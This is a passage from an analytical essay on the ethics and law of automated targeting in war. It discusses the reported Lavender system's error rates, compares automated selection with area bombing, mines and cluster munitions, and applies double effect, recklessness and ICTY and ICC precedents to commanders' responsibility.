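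Human soldiers have error rates too, so a known error rate does not by itself make machine selection unacceptable. But people who take the risk of crossing a bridge also benefit from it, whereas a farmer who lives under a loitering munition may gain nothing from the war. Any acceptable level of error must limit the number of mistakes as well as the rate. Suppose that human analysts choose the wrong person 12 percent of the time and software does so 10 percent of the time. If the software allows an army to attack a thousand people where the analysts could have found only a hundred, the expected number of wrongly selected civilians rises from twelve to a hundred.

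### Lavender

The best-known account of an army working with an error rate of this kind comes from Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, reports on a decision-support system that marks people as suspected members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Its sources are six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. The Israeli military rejects the article's main claims.

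According to these officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants and rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of the people it had selected and found that it had correctly identified their affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. The army then allowed officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. At its peak, Lavender had marked some 37,000 people.

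The sample was large enough to be informative, since a result of 90 percent from three hundred people would have a margin of error of about three and a half points either way. It also measured the right thing, the share of selected people who were correctly selected, rather than the false alarm rate among the population. But "affiliation with Hamas" is a loose description of a lawful target, because Hamas also ran Gaza's police and civil defence. One of the officers told Abraham that Lavender's training data had included civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample used the same loose definition, the true share of fighters could have been lower than 90 percent.

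The sample also covered Lavender at only one setting. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". When the army defined a Hamas operative more broadly, Lavender began to mark police officers and civil defence staff. As in the example of the second hundred targets, the people added by a lower threshold would probably have included a larger share of civilians than the sample did. Multiplying 37,000 by 10 percent therefore doesn't establish that Lavender wrongly marked 3,700 people. The number could be higher, and many of the people marked may never have been attacked.

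Officers still had to check each junior target before a strike. In the text of the report in the AI Incident Database, B. says this check took about twenty seconds and consisted of making sure that the target was a man. The army assumed that the military wings had no women in them, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. The check would catch some errors, but it could not identify a male target as a civilian. B. said the most common mistake happened when a militant had given his telephone to a son, a brother or a stranger, who was then killed in his place.

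That kind of error comes after Lavender's selection and adds to the 10 percent. Suppose, for illustration, that Lavender is right about a man, the telephone is still his, and he is at home when the bomb falls, each 90 percent of the time. If these are independent, all three are true in about 73 percent of strikes. Abraham reports that bombs sometimes hit a house when the intended target was not there, because officers had not checked in real time.

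The permitted number of bystander deaths matters even more for proportionality. Two officers said the army allowed fifteen or twenty civilian deaths for each junior militant in the first weeks. B. said the limit later fell to five, which made it hard to attack anyone whose family was at home, and then rose again. Abraham adds in +972 Magazine's podcast transcript *Uncovering the inner workings of an AI genocide* that The New York Times later confirmed the figure of twenty.

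Fifteen bystanders per strike was a limit, not an average, but it gives a sense of scale. If a thousand strikes each reached that limit and 90 percent of the selections were correct, they would kill 900 militants, 100 wrongly selected civilians and 15,000 bystanders, including 1,500 killed in strikes on the wrongly selected civilians. Selection errors would account for about a tenth of the civilian deaths. Most of the rest would come from the decision to attack junior militants in their homes, which the officers said the army preferred because they were easier to find there.

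A fixed limit like this resembles Zając's price tags, but applies to a family home instead of an open battlefield. Other armies have also used such limits. Peter Gersten, an American general who fought the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria, said that the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero and that an attack expected to kill fifteen civilians needed special permission. Humans could set a limit of twenty without any software, but Lavender reportedly added a long list of people to whom the limit applied.

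### What the Israeli military says

The Israeli military (IDF, 2024) denies most of this. Its account, last updated in October 2026, describes Lavender as a database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that nobody may be attacked solely because they appear in it. According to the IDF, an analyst must examine the evidence independently, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target, and an operational commander decides whether to strike. The IDF says its procedures also require a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike.

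In its reply to the Guardian, the IDF also denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one. This is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of an Israeli military AI centre. According to Abraham, who obtained footage of the lecture, the officer described a machine that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold. He also said that people made the final decisions.

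Some of the disagreement may arise because the IDF mostly describes what its procedures require, while Abraham's officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. Both accounts could be accurate if officers broke the rules or a wartime order relaxed them. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence institute RUSI, cautions that outsiders cannot fully check the reports without access to the systems, but finds that the evidence suggests the army was more interested in speed than accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four of Israel's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and that using them risked violating the laws of war.

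### What the officers foresaw

If the officers Abraham interviewed are right, the people who approved Lavender's use foresaw that it would select civilians. They knew the result of the sample and were planning thousands of strikes. One officer said that "mistakes were treated statistically", meaning that an officer could go ahead without being sure about a particular man because the results were good enough overall. As with the thirty-seventh strike and the hundred, the officers could believe that each man was probably a militant, but their commanders had no such reason to believe that all of them were.

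The officers who carried out the checks are harder to classify. B. approved dozens of targets a day, and at 90 percent accuracy an officer who approved thirty a day would expect three of them to be mistakes. By the end of a week he would know that he had very probably approved attacks on civilians, though he would not know which approvals were mistaken. He cannot say that he foresaw only a small risk unless he considers each approval in isolation.

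None of this makes the wrongly selected civilians' deaths intended in the narrow sense. By their own account, the officers wanted to kill militants, and a civilian's death did not help them do it. The bystanders' deaths were foreseen too, and more precisely, because the army had set a limit on their number. The account gives reason to doubt that anybody weighed those deaths. Applying the same limit to every junior militant means deciding once for the whole group, without considering what killing a particular man would achieve or how likely he was to be a militant.

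The conclusions are different if the IDF's account is right. A database error would not necessarily lead to a mistaken strike, because an analyst would examine the evidence before anyone approved the target. Suppose that ten of a hundred suggestions are wrong, and an analyst working independently catches eight of them without rejecting any real militants. Two of the remaining ninety-two targets, or about 2 percent, would then be wrong. The commanders would still foresee some mistakes in a long campaign, but far fewer, and they could cite the check as a serious attempt to prevent them.

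The calculation depends on how independent the analyst is. Someone who reads only the summary that produced the mistake is likely to repeat it, and someone who listens for a man's voice is not checking for that mistake. The IDF says that its tools make errors less likely, but its account gives no error rate for the process as a whole. Without one, we cannot say how many wrongful deaths its commanders should have expected.

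The IDF told the Guardian that commanders must judge proportionality on the information available before a strike, not on its results. That states the law correctly, and it protects a commander whose reasonable forecast turns out badly. But if the army did check several hundred of Lavender's selections and found one in ten to be wrong, the error rate was known before the strikes, and the rule does not protect anyone whose forecast already included those errors.

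Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports that Lavender has been called a "Crimes Against Humanity Machine", and that the IDF rejects any suggestion of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people. An error rate can show what the people who knew it should have expected, but not what they were trying to achieve, so it cannot settle that dispute.

### Human mistakes

B. defended Lavender by saying that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and that the machine did its work coldly. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller similarly argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare these weapons with an imaginary soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and is never overcome by anger or fear. Decades of psychological research suggest that no such soldier exists, least of all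 in combat.

People make mistakes when they select targets without a machine, as two American strikes in Afghanistan show. In August 1998 the United States fired cruise missiles at a supposed meeting of al-Qaeda's leaders near Khost. Chapa recounts that the missiles hit where they were meant to, but Osama bin Laden was in Kandahar. On 29 August 2021, as American forces were leaving Kabul, military staff followed a white Toyota for about eight hours because they believed its driver was preparing an attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and what they took for explosives were probably containers of water. The missile strike killed ten civilians, including seven children.

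Even with more time, a human reviewer can repeat a mistake made by software or by another person. Before the Kabul strike, the people watching Ahmadi had far longer than twenty seconds, but once they suspected him, they took ordinary errands as further evidence. An Air Force investigation attributed the mistake to confirmation bias and poor communication, and found no violation of the law.

These cases show that human selection can go terribly wrong, but they do not give a rate to compare with Lavender's 90 percent. To calculate one, we would also need to know how often human analysts were right, under similar conditions and with the same definition of a fighter. Heller's argument refutes the claim that machines are unacceptable merely because they make mistakes, but it does not show that a given machine makes fewer mistakes than human analysts do.

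The comparison also works only if we can separate a machine's mistakes from people's. According to the officers, people decided to include civil defence workers in Lavender's training data, lowered the threshold when targets ran short, and decided that a man's voice was enough confirmation. In that sense, many of Lavender's errors were human errors that software applied to a whole population. Other errors are less directly human. If a munition learns to recognise the shade of pine trees, nobody chose to teach it that, although somebody chose the photographs and decided when to stop testing.

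Software repeats its mistakes more consistently than people do. A tired analyst may confuse two men with the same name one day and tell them apart the next, while a program with that fault will probably confuse every such pair until somebody corrects it. This makes its errors more dangerous at scale, but also easier to measure and foresee. An army that has tested its software on several hundred people has an estimate of how often it selects the wrong person, so it can't say, as an army that never counted its analysts' mistakes could, that it did not know how many civilians to expect among the dead. It has to justify going ahead despite that estimate.

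## Automated selection compared with area bombing and mines

The air forces that bombed German cities in the Second World War also knew before each raid that they would kill civilians. At night they mostly did not try to hit particular buildings or people. Critics of automated targeting compare it with those raids, while its defenders think it is closer to the opposite, because the machine selects a specific target. To judge between them, we need to know what was wrong with area bombing.

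### Ford and Anscombe on the bombing of cities

Ford (1944), an American Jesuit, wrote *The Morality of Obliteration Bombing* while the raids were still going on. He accepted that the Allies were fighting a just war and objected only to one of their methods. He defined obliteration bombing as strategic bombing that targets a large part of a city instead of a definite factory or bridge. The target covers one-third to two-thirds of the built-up area, and the attackers deliberately include the districts where workers live with their families.

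Not every Allied raid fitted this definition. Early in the war, the British government insisted that its crews aim only at military objectives in the narrow sense, but it changed this policy in 1942. At the Casablanca conference the following January, the Allied chiefs of staff ordered their air forces to attack German industry and undermine "the morale of the German people". According to an official American account that Ford quotes, the British were assigned to destroy the great cities and the American Eighth Air Force to destroy key industries, though American crews sometimes joined in area attacks. When the Allies bombed Rome, they took extreme care to hit only military objectives. In Hamburg, by British reports, they wiped out more than nine square miles, including the city's largest workers' district.

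The British air minister told Parliament in 1943 that his bombers' targets were always military, but that bombing them at night necessarily meant bombing the areas around them. This is Strategic Bomber's defence. If it were true of Hamburg, the deaths of the people there would have been foreseen but not intended.

Ford thought it dishonest to tell an air strategist to "let go his bombs, but withhold his intention". He quoted another American priest, John Ryan, who had argued that destroying a whole city reverses the relation that double effect requires. The factory is destroyed as part of the city, so the military gain is incidental to the civilian deaths. Ford also pointed to the order about morale. People under bombardment lose morale mainly because the bombs may kill them, so anyone who intends the terror must also intend the injuries and deaths that produce it.

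The argument about morale is stronger than the one about scale. A danger that never killed anyone would soon stop frightening people, which answers the reply Bennett imagined Terror Bomber making, that terror requires only danger and not deaths. The argument about scale is weak because even a hundred thousand deaths can be foreseen without being intended. Ford also suggested asking whether the harm in fact contributes to the result the attacker wants, even if nobody chose it as a means. By that test, Strategic Bomber would count as Terror Bomber whenever the deaths around the factory he bombed happened to lower morale.

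A harder case is the British plan to "de-house" German workers so that they would miss work. The plan would have worked as well if everyone had been in a deep shelter when the houses were destroyed, so one could argue that the deaths were not intended. Ford expected many people to dismiss this argument as playing with words. Quinn's idea of direct agency gives a clearer reason for condemning the plan. The bombers deliberately destroyed people's homes around them because doing so served their purpose, and this killed many of them, so the bombers were direct agents of the harm whether or not they wanted anyone dead.

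Besides his argument about intention, Ford weighed the harm of area bombing against its benefit. He estimated that at least two-thirds of the people in an industrial area such as Boston had no close connection with the fighting. He argued that killing them was a certain and immediate evil, while the benefit was so speculative that even Churchill had called the policy an experiment.

Anscombe (1956), in *Mr. Truman's Degree*, objected to Oxford's plan to honour the president who had ordered the atomic bombings. She allowed that someone who attacks many factories and dockyards as carefully as possible is certain to kill some innocent people, and that this is not murder. But sometimes an attacker can destroy what he wants only by making something that contains large numbers of innocent people the "object" of his attack. Anscombe thought he cannot very well say then that they died by accident.

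In *War and Murder*, Anscombe (1961) argued that Catholics had come to think of an intention as an inner act that a person can produce at will. On this view, a bomber could make any raid lawful by giving himself a little speech about what he meant to be doing. Anscombe called this "double-think about double effect" and replied that people intend the means they choose, whatever they tell themselves.

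Walzer's argument, by contrast, did not require the deaths to be unintended. In *Just and Unjust Wars* he argued that Britain faced a "supreme emergency" early in the war, when Germany might have won and bombers were Britain's only offensive weapon. He thought a state in such an emergency may override the immunity of civilians. But he held that the mass killing of German civilians could not be justified once Germany was clearly heading for defeat, according to The Past's *War Classics*. Some critics find the emergency exception hard to reconcile with his condemnation of terrorism. Even if he is right, his argument would excuse very little automated targeting, since few armies that use it face a threat comparable to Nazi conquest.

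### Attacks aimed at nothing in particular

After the war, governments agreed on a rule that does not require anyone to have wanted civilians dead. Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I prohibits indiscriminate attacks, which it defines as:

- attacks not directed at a specific military objective;
- attacks that use a weapon or method that cannot be directed at one;
- attacks that use a weapon or method whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires.

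In each case, the attack must also be of a kind liable to strike soldiers and civilians alike. Article 51(5) adds two examples: a bombardment that treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town as a single target, and an attack that breaks the rule of proportionality.

Suppose an artillery officer hears that an enemy platoon is somewhere in a village. He believes that most of the villagers have fled, hopes that the rest will follow, and spreads two hundred shells evenly over the village. He intends to kill whichever soldiers are there and no one else, but he has no way to attack them that distinguishes them from the villagers. His attack is indiscriminate because he aimed it at the village, and it would be so even if every villager happened to survive.

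The treaty rule is therefore broader than Lazar's definition of discrimination, which prohibits only the intentional killing of noncombatants. The officer could pass double effect's tests of intention and means and still break the rule. The same would be true of the British night raids even as the air minister described them, if the crews treated factories and railway yards scattered across a town as one target.

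An attack aimed at something specific can also fail because of its effects. A Dutch correspondent told Anscombe that British bombers had breached the sea dykes in Zeeland to trap retreating German troops, and that hundreds of people had drowned. Although the bombers could aim at a dyke, nobody could control where the water went.

### A barrage, a minefield and a searching weapon

Enemy armoured vehicles are hiding somewhere in a market town and will attack after dark. A commander can shell the whole district, lay anti-vehicle mines on the roads out of town, or launch a dozen loitering munitions that search for armour by its shape and heat. Each method is likely to destroy six armoured vehicles and kill ten civilians. With the munitions, six of the civilians killed would be drivers of tractors and heavy lorries that the software misidentifies as armour, and the other four would be bystanders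 near real armoured vehicles.

| | Barrage | Minefield | Loitering munitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is anything specific aimed at? | No, only the district | Armoured vehicles, by means of a crude trigger | Armoured vehicles, by means of a target profile |
| Does the plan need the civilian deaths? | No | No | No |
| Can the effects be limited? | To a place and a time, but not to armour | To a place, but only to a time if the mines disarm themselves | To a place, a time and a number of strikes |
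| What decides who is hit? | Where the shells land | Who drives over a mine | What matches the profile, and who is nearby |

All three plans would work just as well if every civilian left town, so double effect's condition on means does not distinguish them. Proportionality does not distinguish them either, because the deaths and the military gain are the same in all three. If nothing else mattered, the commander would have no reason to prefer one plan over another.

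Suppose instead that the armoured vehicles left an hour before the attack. The barrage still kills ten people. The mines kill whoever drives over them, and more mines remain because no armour has set any off. The munitions do not kill the four bystanders, because the armour they would have been near is gone. The munitions could still kill the six drivers, or more, because those that would have dived on armour are still searching. With a profile that excluded tractors and lorries, they would find no target and kill nobody.

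This gives a rough measure of how discriminating an attack is, based on how much what it hits depends on where the enemy is. The barrage is an area weapon, meaning it strikes a whole area without aiming at separate targets inside it, so what it hits hardly depends on the enemy's location. What the munitions hit depends somewhat on the enemy's location, and better software could make this dependence much stronger.

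This supports the position Wood defends with the bomb and the drone. A weapon that can do part of the sorting is better than one that can do none. Such a weapon can do nearly all of the sorting when the target has no civilian counterpart, as with an incoming missile or, in Wood's view, a warship.

### Being singled out

The barrage kills people who are in the area it hits, while the tractor drivers die because of the vehicles they are driving. Even if the commander intended neither kind of death, this difference affects who is in danger and what they can do to avoid it.

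Suppose 2,000 civilians live in the district and fifty of them drive tractors or heavy lorries. The barrage gives each of the 2,000 a 0.5 percent chance of being killed. The munitions give each driver a 12 percent chance and everyone else a chance of about 0.2 percent. The expected total is ten deaths in both cases, but a driver is twenty-four times as likely to be killed by the munitions as by the barrage.

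A better weapon might kill only three drivers and one bystander. That would save six lives compared with the barrage, but each driver's risk would still be 6 percent. Wood's command centre avoids this difficulty because the bomb would have killed everybody the drone would shoot. In the market town, the drivers could reasonably ask why most of the danger should fall on them. The commander has a serious answer, that six more people will live, but she cannot tell the drivers that they have nothing to lose.

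The drivers are also less able to protect themselves. People can escape a barrage by leaving the district, if they have a warning and somewhere to go, and a fence can keep them out of a minefield. A driver's tractor puts him at risk wherever the munitions are searching. He could leave it at home, but only if he knew that tractors match the profile. The army has a good reason not to tell him, since the enemy could use the same information to disguise its armour.

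The munitions are still less indiscriminate than the barrage, but even when they kill fewer people, the commander may not have treated everyone fairly. She could protect the drivers without revealing the profile by closing the roads for the night or telling people to stay off them.

### Thousands of aimed strikes

Automated selection can also produce so many targets that the results look like area bombing. If software identifies a suspected fighter in 250 of a district's 500 houses, and an army bombs those houses one by one over three weeks, half the houses will be destroyed even though every bomb was aimed at a particular man. That share is well within the range Ford gave for obliteration bombing. Pratt (2024) said that the results of Israel's AI-assisted targeting in Gaza could resemble saturation bombing.

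The campaign in the 500 houses does not meet Ford's definition, because each target is a definite object. It also falls outside the treaty's rule on area bombardment, which prohibits treating separate objectives as one, because this army treats each objective separately. The army must therefore judge whether each strike is proportionate, but nobody has to make that judgement for the district as a whole.

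Even if each of 250 strikes was justified, the whole campaign may not have been, because some harms get worse as they accumulate. The first family to lose its house can move in with neighbours, while the two-hundredth may have nowhere to go. A district can manage without one of its bakeries but not without all of them. The ICRC holds that commanders must count such indirect or "reverberating" effects if they are reasonably foreseeable. The officer who approves the two-hundredth strike therefore has to consider the effects of the first 199, which a fixed limit on deaths per strike does not account for.

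Similar results do not prove a similar intention. We could infer what the army was aiming at from what it did when a man on the list moved away. If it left his old house alone and looked for him elsewhere, it was after the men, but if it bombed the house anyway, the list had become an excuse for bombing. According to the officers' account of Lavender, the army lowered the threshold on days without enough targets. That is some evidence that it wanted to keep bombing, but a wish to kill as many militants as possible would explain it equally well.

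Feser (2025) applies Anscombe's charge of abusing double effect to much of the commentary on Gaza, though he holds that Israel had a right and a duty to retaliate. The charge is fair against anyone who thinks a militant's name on the order is enough. The name can serve the same purpose as the bomber's little speech to himself about what he intends, if the people approving strikes no longer care whether it is the right name or who else is in the house.

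Anscombe's other distinction is harder to apply to a target list. If one name in fifty is wrong, the list resembles her example of factories and dockyards, which an army can attack with care even though some innocent people will certainly die. If half the names are wrong, the list itself includes large numbers of innocent people, and an army that attacks everyone on it can hardly call their deaths accidental. Anscombe gave no figure for where the first case becomes the second, but she thought it absurd to refuse to draw any line because an exact one is impossible.

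### Mines and cluster munitions

Long before they had targeting software, armies used weapons whose victims nobody could name in advance. The ICRC describes mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons because a sensor sets them off without any further human decision. The sensor may be just a pressure plate.

Anscombe complained that a court had recently acquitted a man whose booby trap killed a thief. She thought the man had aimed at killing, although he was out at the time and may not have known who would come. If she was right, a minelayer can also aim at killing a stranger. But she thought that soldiers, unlike private citizens, may aim to kill enemy fighters, so on her principles a minefield is not wrong simply because it is a lethal trap. Whether it is wrong depends largely on who else might walk into it.

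Governments approached mines in much the same way. In 1907 they agreed that some naval mines must become harmless once the user loses control of them. A 1996 protocol on land mines required fences, monitoring and limits on how long mines stay active. It also extended the ban on area bombardment to land mines. Most states soon decided that these precautions were not enough for mines that people set off, and in 1997 they agreed to ban those completely, but not mines designed to be set off by vehicles.

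These rules addressed the danger that a child as well as a soldier could set off a mine, possibly years after the war had ended. None of them depended on showing that minelayers wanted to kill civilians.

A munition that searches for four hours and then destroys itself does not remain dangerous long after it is deployed, as a mine can, and its sensors can detect much more than weight. It is worse than a mine in another respect, because it moves around searching for targets, while a mine stays where someone put it.

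How well the precedent fits weapons that target people depends partly on what their sensors can recognise. The ICRC warns that a soldier who puts down his rifle and raises his hands may look, in sensor data, much like one lifting a rifle to fire. Wood replies that machines can already recognise people laying down their arms and raising their hands, and cites South Korean sentry guns whose makers reportedly gave them this ability. Recognising a standard gesture would make a weapon far more discriminating than a mine, but it would not help a wounded man who cannot raise his arms.

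Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over an area. The 2008 treaty against them does not cover a weapon with fewer than ten such bombs if, among other conditions, each is designed to find and attack "a single target object" and can destroy or deactivate itself electronically. The drafters made this exception because such weapons should avoid the indiscriminate effects of other cluster munitions. They therefore accepted machine selection as part of the way to prevent those effects, but only with limits on the number of bombs and how long they remain dangerous. Legal commentators take "object" to mean things like vehicles, not people.

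### Profile, zone and duration

The same limits help show when using an autonomous weapon becomes indiscriminate. A target profile is most dangerous when it also fits something civilians in the area have. The ICRC contrasts a weapon that responds to the sonar signature and movement of a military submarine with one that targets utility trucks the enemy has taken over for its soldiers. Few merchant ships resemble the submarine, but fleeing families may be driving the same kind of truck.

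The trucks raise another problem, because a truck is a lawful target only while soldiers are using it. The same truck could carry troops at noon and furniture at two, and recognizing the model, even perfectly, would not reveal which was inside. The ICRC therefore wants to restrict these weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars, and to exclude things that become targets through their use or location, such as a hotel where troops are staying.

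A profile can also be dangerous because its user does not understand it. The user needs to know how the sensors work at night and in bad weather, and how the enemy might deceive them.

For civil wars, where fighters may not wear uniforms, Wood suggests a cautious profile. The system would treat each person as a civilian until it detected that person using a weapon in a hostile way, such as pointing it at friendly soldiers. It would miss lookouts and people laying roadside bombs, but those mistakes would spare people. A bodyguard or a farmer defending his home might still match the profile.

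The zone matters because the same target profile can distinguish military targets from civilian objects in one place but not in another. A weapon that detects tank engines by sound may be safe to use in an empty desert but not beside a quarry, where heavy machinery may sound similar. It also matters whether anyone can keep civilians out of the zone and whether the weapon will stay inside it.

A longer search can have the same effect even if neither the profile nor the zone changes. On the farmland there were three launchers, and the software recognised 90 percent of launchers and mistook 1 percent of lorries for them. If sixty lorries an hour cross the zone, the software would select, on average, 2.7 launchers and 2.4 lorries in four hours. If the army extends the search to two days, replacing each munition as it is used, the software would select about twenty-nine lorries but still only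 2.7 launchers, because new lorries keep entering the zone while the number of launchers stays at three.

In the two-day search, about twenty-nine of the roughly thirty-two strikes would have happened even if there had never been a launcher in the zone. By the measure used for the market town, the attack has become almost as indiscriminate as a barrage, although the software is as accurate as it was on the first morning. Limiting the search to three strikes or ending it once the launchers were gone would prevent most of this, but limiting only the area would not.

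The four-hour search is a harder case. The ICRC's standard rules it out, but Wood's could allow it if the launchers mattered enough. Wood's standard is sensible when mistakes are rare, but much less persuasive when nearly half the selected vehicles are lorries. The commander can then hardly say that she is directing her munitions at launchers rather than at large vehicles, some of which are launchers.

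Someone who sends munitions over a road without asking about its traffic has the same intention whether the road is empty or the busiest in the province.

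## Recklessness and indifference between intending and foreseeing

Suppose that before the commander launches her munitions over the farmland, the manufacturer warns her in a message that the software sometimes mistakes pipes for rocket tubes, and that a free update that takes a minute to install will correct the fault. If she wanted to kill lorry drivers, she would make sure that nobody installed the update, whereas if she wanted to spare them, she would install it at once. Instead, she reads the first few lines and closes the message because she does not care whether a lorry driver dies.

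She does not intend a driver's death in the narrow sense, because her plan would work just as well on an empty road. She also does not foresee a death in the way Strategic Bomber does, since she thinks there may be no lorries that afternoon. But it seems wrong to class her with the commander who spent a month testing the munition against farm vehicles.

Indifference does not depend on how likely the harm is. Strategic Bomber could be just as indifferent to deaths he is certain he will cause and still meet double effect's conditions on intention and means.

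### Walzer's second intention

Walzer thought this was a serious flaw in the traditional principle. In *Just and Unjust Wars* he objected that not intending civilian deaths is too easy, because soldiers in battle are mostly thinking about the enemy. His revised version requires two intentions. The attacker must aim only at the military target, and he must also aim to reduce the harm he foresees to civilians, even if he must make sacrifices to do so.

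One of Walzer's examples is Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who cleared cellars with grenades. The safest method was to throw the grenade first and look afterwards. But some of the cellars had civilians in them, so Richards and his companion shouted down before they threw, although a German soldier hiding below could have come out shooting. Once, after two shouts and no reply, they were about to pull the pins when a woman answered. If they had not shouted, they would still have intended to kill only Germans.

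Walzer thought soldiers had to accept risk only up to the point where any more would almost certainly ruin the operation or cause losses too heavy for it to be repeated.

The commander on the farmland is in no danger from her own munitions, so precautions have different drawbacks for her. She could tighten the target profile. Suppose a stricter setting recognises 80 percent of launchers instead of 90 percent, but mistakes only 0.2 percent of lorries for launchers instead of 1 percent. With three launchers and three hundred lorries in the zone, she should expect to hit 2.4 fewer lorries and 0.3 fewer launchers. She could also shorten the search, but the weapon would then miss any launcher that arrived late. Keeping a human check would require a radio link, which the enemy might jam, and would give a launcher time to drive away. Tests against local vehicles would cost money and delay the weapon's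 use.

Richards risked his own life, but most of these costs fall on other people. If a launcher survives because the commander tightened the profile, its rockets will land on her troops. She may be too ready to risk their lives, or too ready to use their safety as an excuse for doing nothing. Walzer's phrase "costs to himself" therefore has to cover costs to the attacker's side, and somebody has to decide how much danger to soldiers to accept in order to spare a driver.

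What an attacker is willing to give up to protect the drivers is good evidence of whether she has the second intention. The sacrifice has no value in itself, since the free update would protect them as well as an expensive one. If she would install a free update but would not shorten the search by ten minutes, her concern for the drivers is slight. If she keeps a human check that she knows catches almost nothing, such as twenty seconds spent listening for a man's voice, she is not trying to reduce the harm.

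### The law's scale of mental states

Criminal lawyers distinguish more states of mind than double effect does. This table applies their main categories to the lorry driver's death.

| State of mind | The commander's attitude to hitting a lorry driver | In double effect's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | She wants it to happen, or needs it for her plan | Intended |
| Knowledge | She is practically certain that it will happen | Foreseen |
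| Dolus eventualis | She sees that it may happen and accepts it | Foreseen only as a possibility |
| Recklessness | She knows there is a risk and takes it without good enough reason | Foreseen only as a possibility |
| Negligence | She has not noticed the risk, but should have | Neither |

Dolus eventualis, a category from civil law systems such as Germany's, overlaps with recklessness. Suppose two commanders read that the munition sometimes hits lorries, and both launch it without good reason. One thinks, "If it hits one, so be it." The other convinces herself that it won't hit one this time. Both are reckless, but only the first has dolus eventualis, because she accepted that someone might die.

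Definitions of recklessness vary. The ICRC's commentary on Additional Protocol I defines it as the attitude of someone who, without being certain of a result, "accepts the possibility of it happening". This is closer to dolus eventualis and might not cover the optimistic commander.

Some legal systems treat dolus eventualis as a form of intent. This sense of intent is even broader than Sidgwick's, because the person need not think the harm probable. A court that convicts someone on this basis has not found that she aimed to harm the victim.

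Indifference can also move a person down the scale. If the commander had cared so little about the drivers that the danger to them never crossed her mind, she would not have accepted or knowingly risked harm to them. She would be merely negligent, although her attitude may be worse than that of a commander who worried about the drivers and launched anyway.

### Galić and Martić

The main precedents for placing indiscriminate attacks between intending and foreseeing come from the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps that besieged Sarajevo and shelled and sniped at its civilians. At his trial the ICTY, the United Nations tribunal for those wars, ruled that an attacker makes civilians the object of attack "wilfully" if he attacks them recklessly, but not if he is negligent. It added that attacks that strike soldiers and civilians without distinction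 may qualify as direct attacks on civilians, and that an apparently disproportionate attack may be evidence that civilians were the real target.

Prosecutors could therefore argue either that a commander was reckless about civilians or that he intended to target them. Jain (2021), in *Autonomous cyber capabilities and individual criminal responsibility for war crimes*, describes the judges' ruling on a shell that hit Sarajevo's Markale market in February 1994. The judges traced the shell to territory held by Galić's corps, noted that there were no military targets nearby, and found that the attackers had made civilians their object either intentionally or recklessly, without needing to decide which.

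In its 2016 judgment on the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, which the Case Matrix Network quotes, the tribunal kept to this standard, again including recklessness and excluding negligence. The judges also said that the prosecution need not prove an intent to attack particular civilians, so an attacker can be convicted even if he never knew who his victims would be.

Milan Martić's case depended more on the weapon. Martić, the president of a breakaway Serb state in Croatia, ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb on 2 and 3 May 1995. An Orkan launcher fired the rockets from about 49 kilometres away, and at that range they could land roughly a kilometre off target in any direction. Martić said he had been aiming at military sites in the city and did not understand the Orkan's effects. The ICTY (2008) rejected his appeal, holding that judges can infer a direct attack on civilians from the use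 of an indiscriminate weapon, and that the trial judges had reasonably found that Martić knew the weapon's effects. News coverage of the first day's attack had also made those effects widely known before the second.

Martić is not a clear example of indifference. He had earlier spoken of attacking the city itself, and a United Nations envoy reported that he talked of rocket attacks that would leave 100,000 people dead. These statements made it easier to infer his intention from the use of the Orkan.

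The same inference is harder to draw about the farmland, because the munition flew accurately into one lorry, whereas the Orkan scattered its rockets. A judge would need to know which vehicles the software confused with launchers, how many of them used the road, and whether the commander knew. If she had seen figures showing that about twenty-nine of thirty-two strikes in the two-day search would hit lorries, that search would look much like Zagreb, but a single mistaken strike in a four-hour search would not.

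### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court has a stricter standard. *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) explains that the court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In a 2009 decision, the court's judges interpreted this awareness as near certainty and excluded dolus eventualis, although scholars still disagree about whether they should have.

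The statute contains no separate crime of indiscriminate attack. Bo writes in *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the court has dealt with such attacks under the crime of intentionally attacking civilians. Bo thinks this crime is a poor fit because people who attack indiscriminately are usually taking a risk rather than aiming at civilians. Failing to verify a target or call off an attack breaches the law of war but is not in itself a crime under the statute.

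The court's rules for disproportionate attacks are even more favourable to a commander who does not care. Coco points out that a conviction requires the commander to have known that the attack would cause clearly excessive harm, and to have judged it excessive herself. A commander who never compared the civilian deaths with the military gain made no such judgement and may escape conviction, while one who judged the harm excessive and attacked anyway could go to prison.

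A general who orders a hundred strikes using a system that selects targets correctly 90 percent of the time is a difficult case under these rules. Bo writes that the statute covers someone who is virtually certain that an attack will be directed against civilians. The general might meet that standard if the judges treated the campaign as one attack, but if they considered each strike separately, he would have known only of a one in ten chance of a wrong selection each time.

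### When the machine changes what people know

Many lawyers would accept a lower standard. In *Autonomous Weapons and the Responsibility Gap in light of the Mens Rea* (2021), Bo argues that dolus eventualis and recklessness would better capture what is criminal about knowingly accepting the risk that an AI-assisted attack will kill civilians. The commander who closed the manufacturer's message would be an example if she had read enough of it to learn of the fault. But Bo concludes that in most cases where people work with machines, the users would not meet even these standards, because the machine changes the conditions in which they think and decide.

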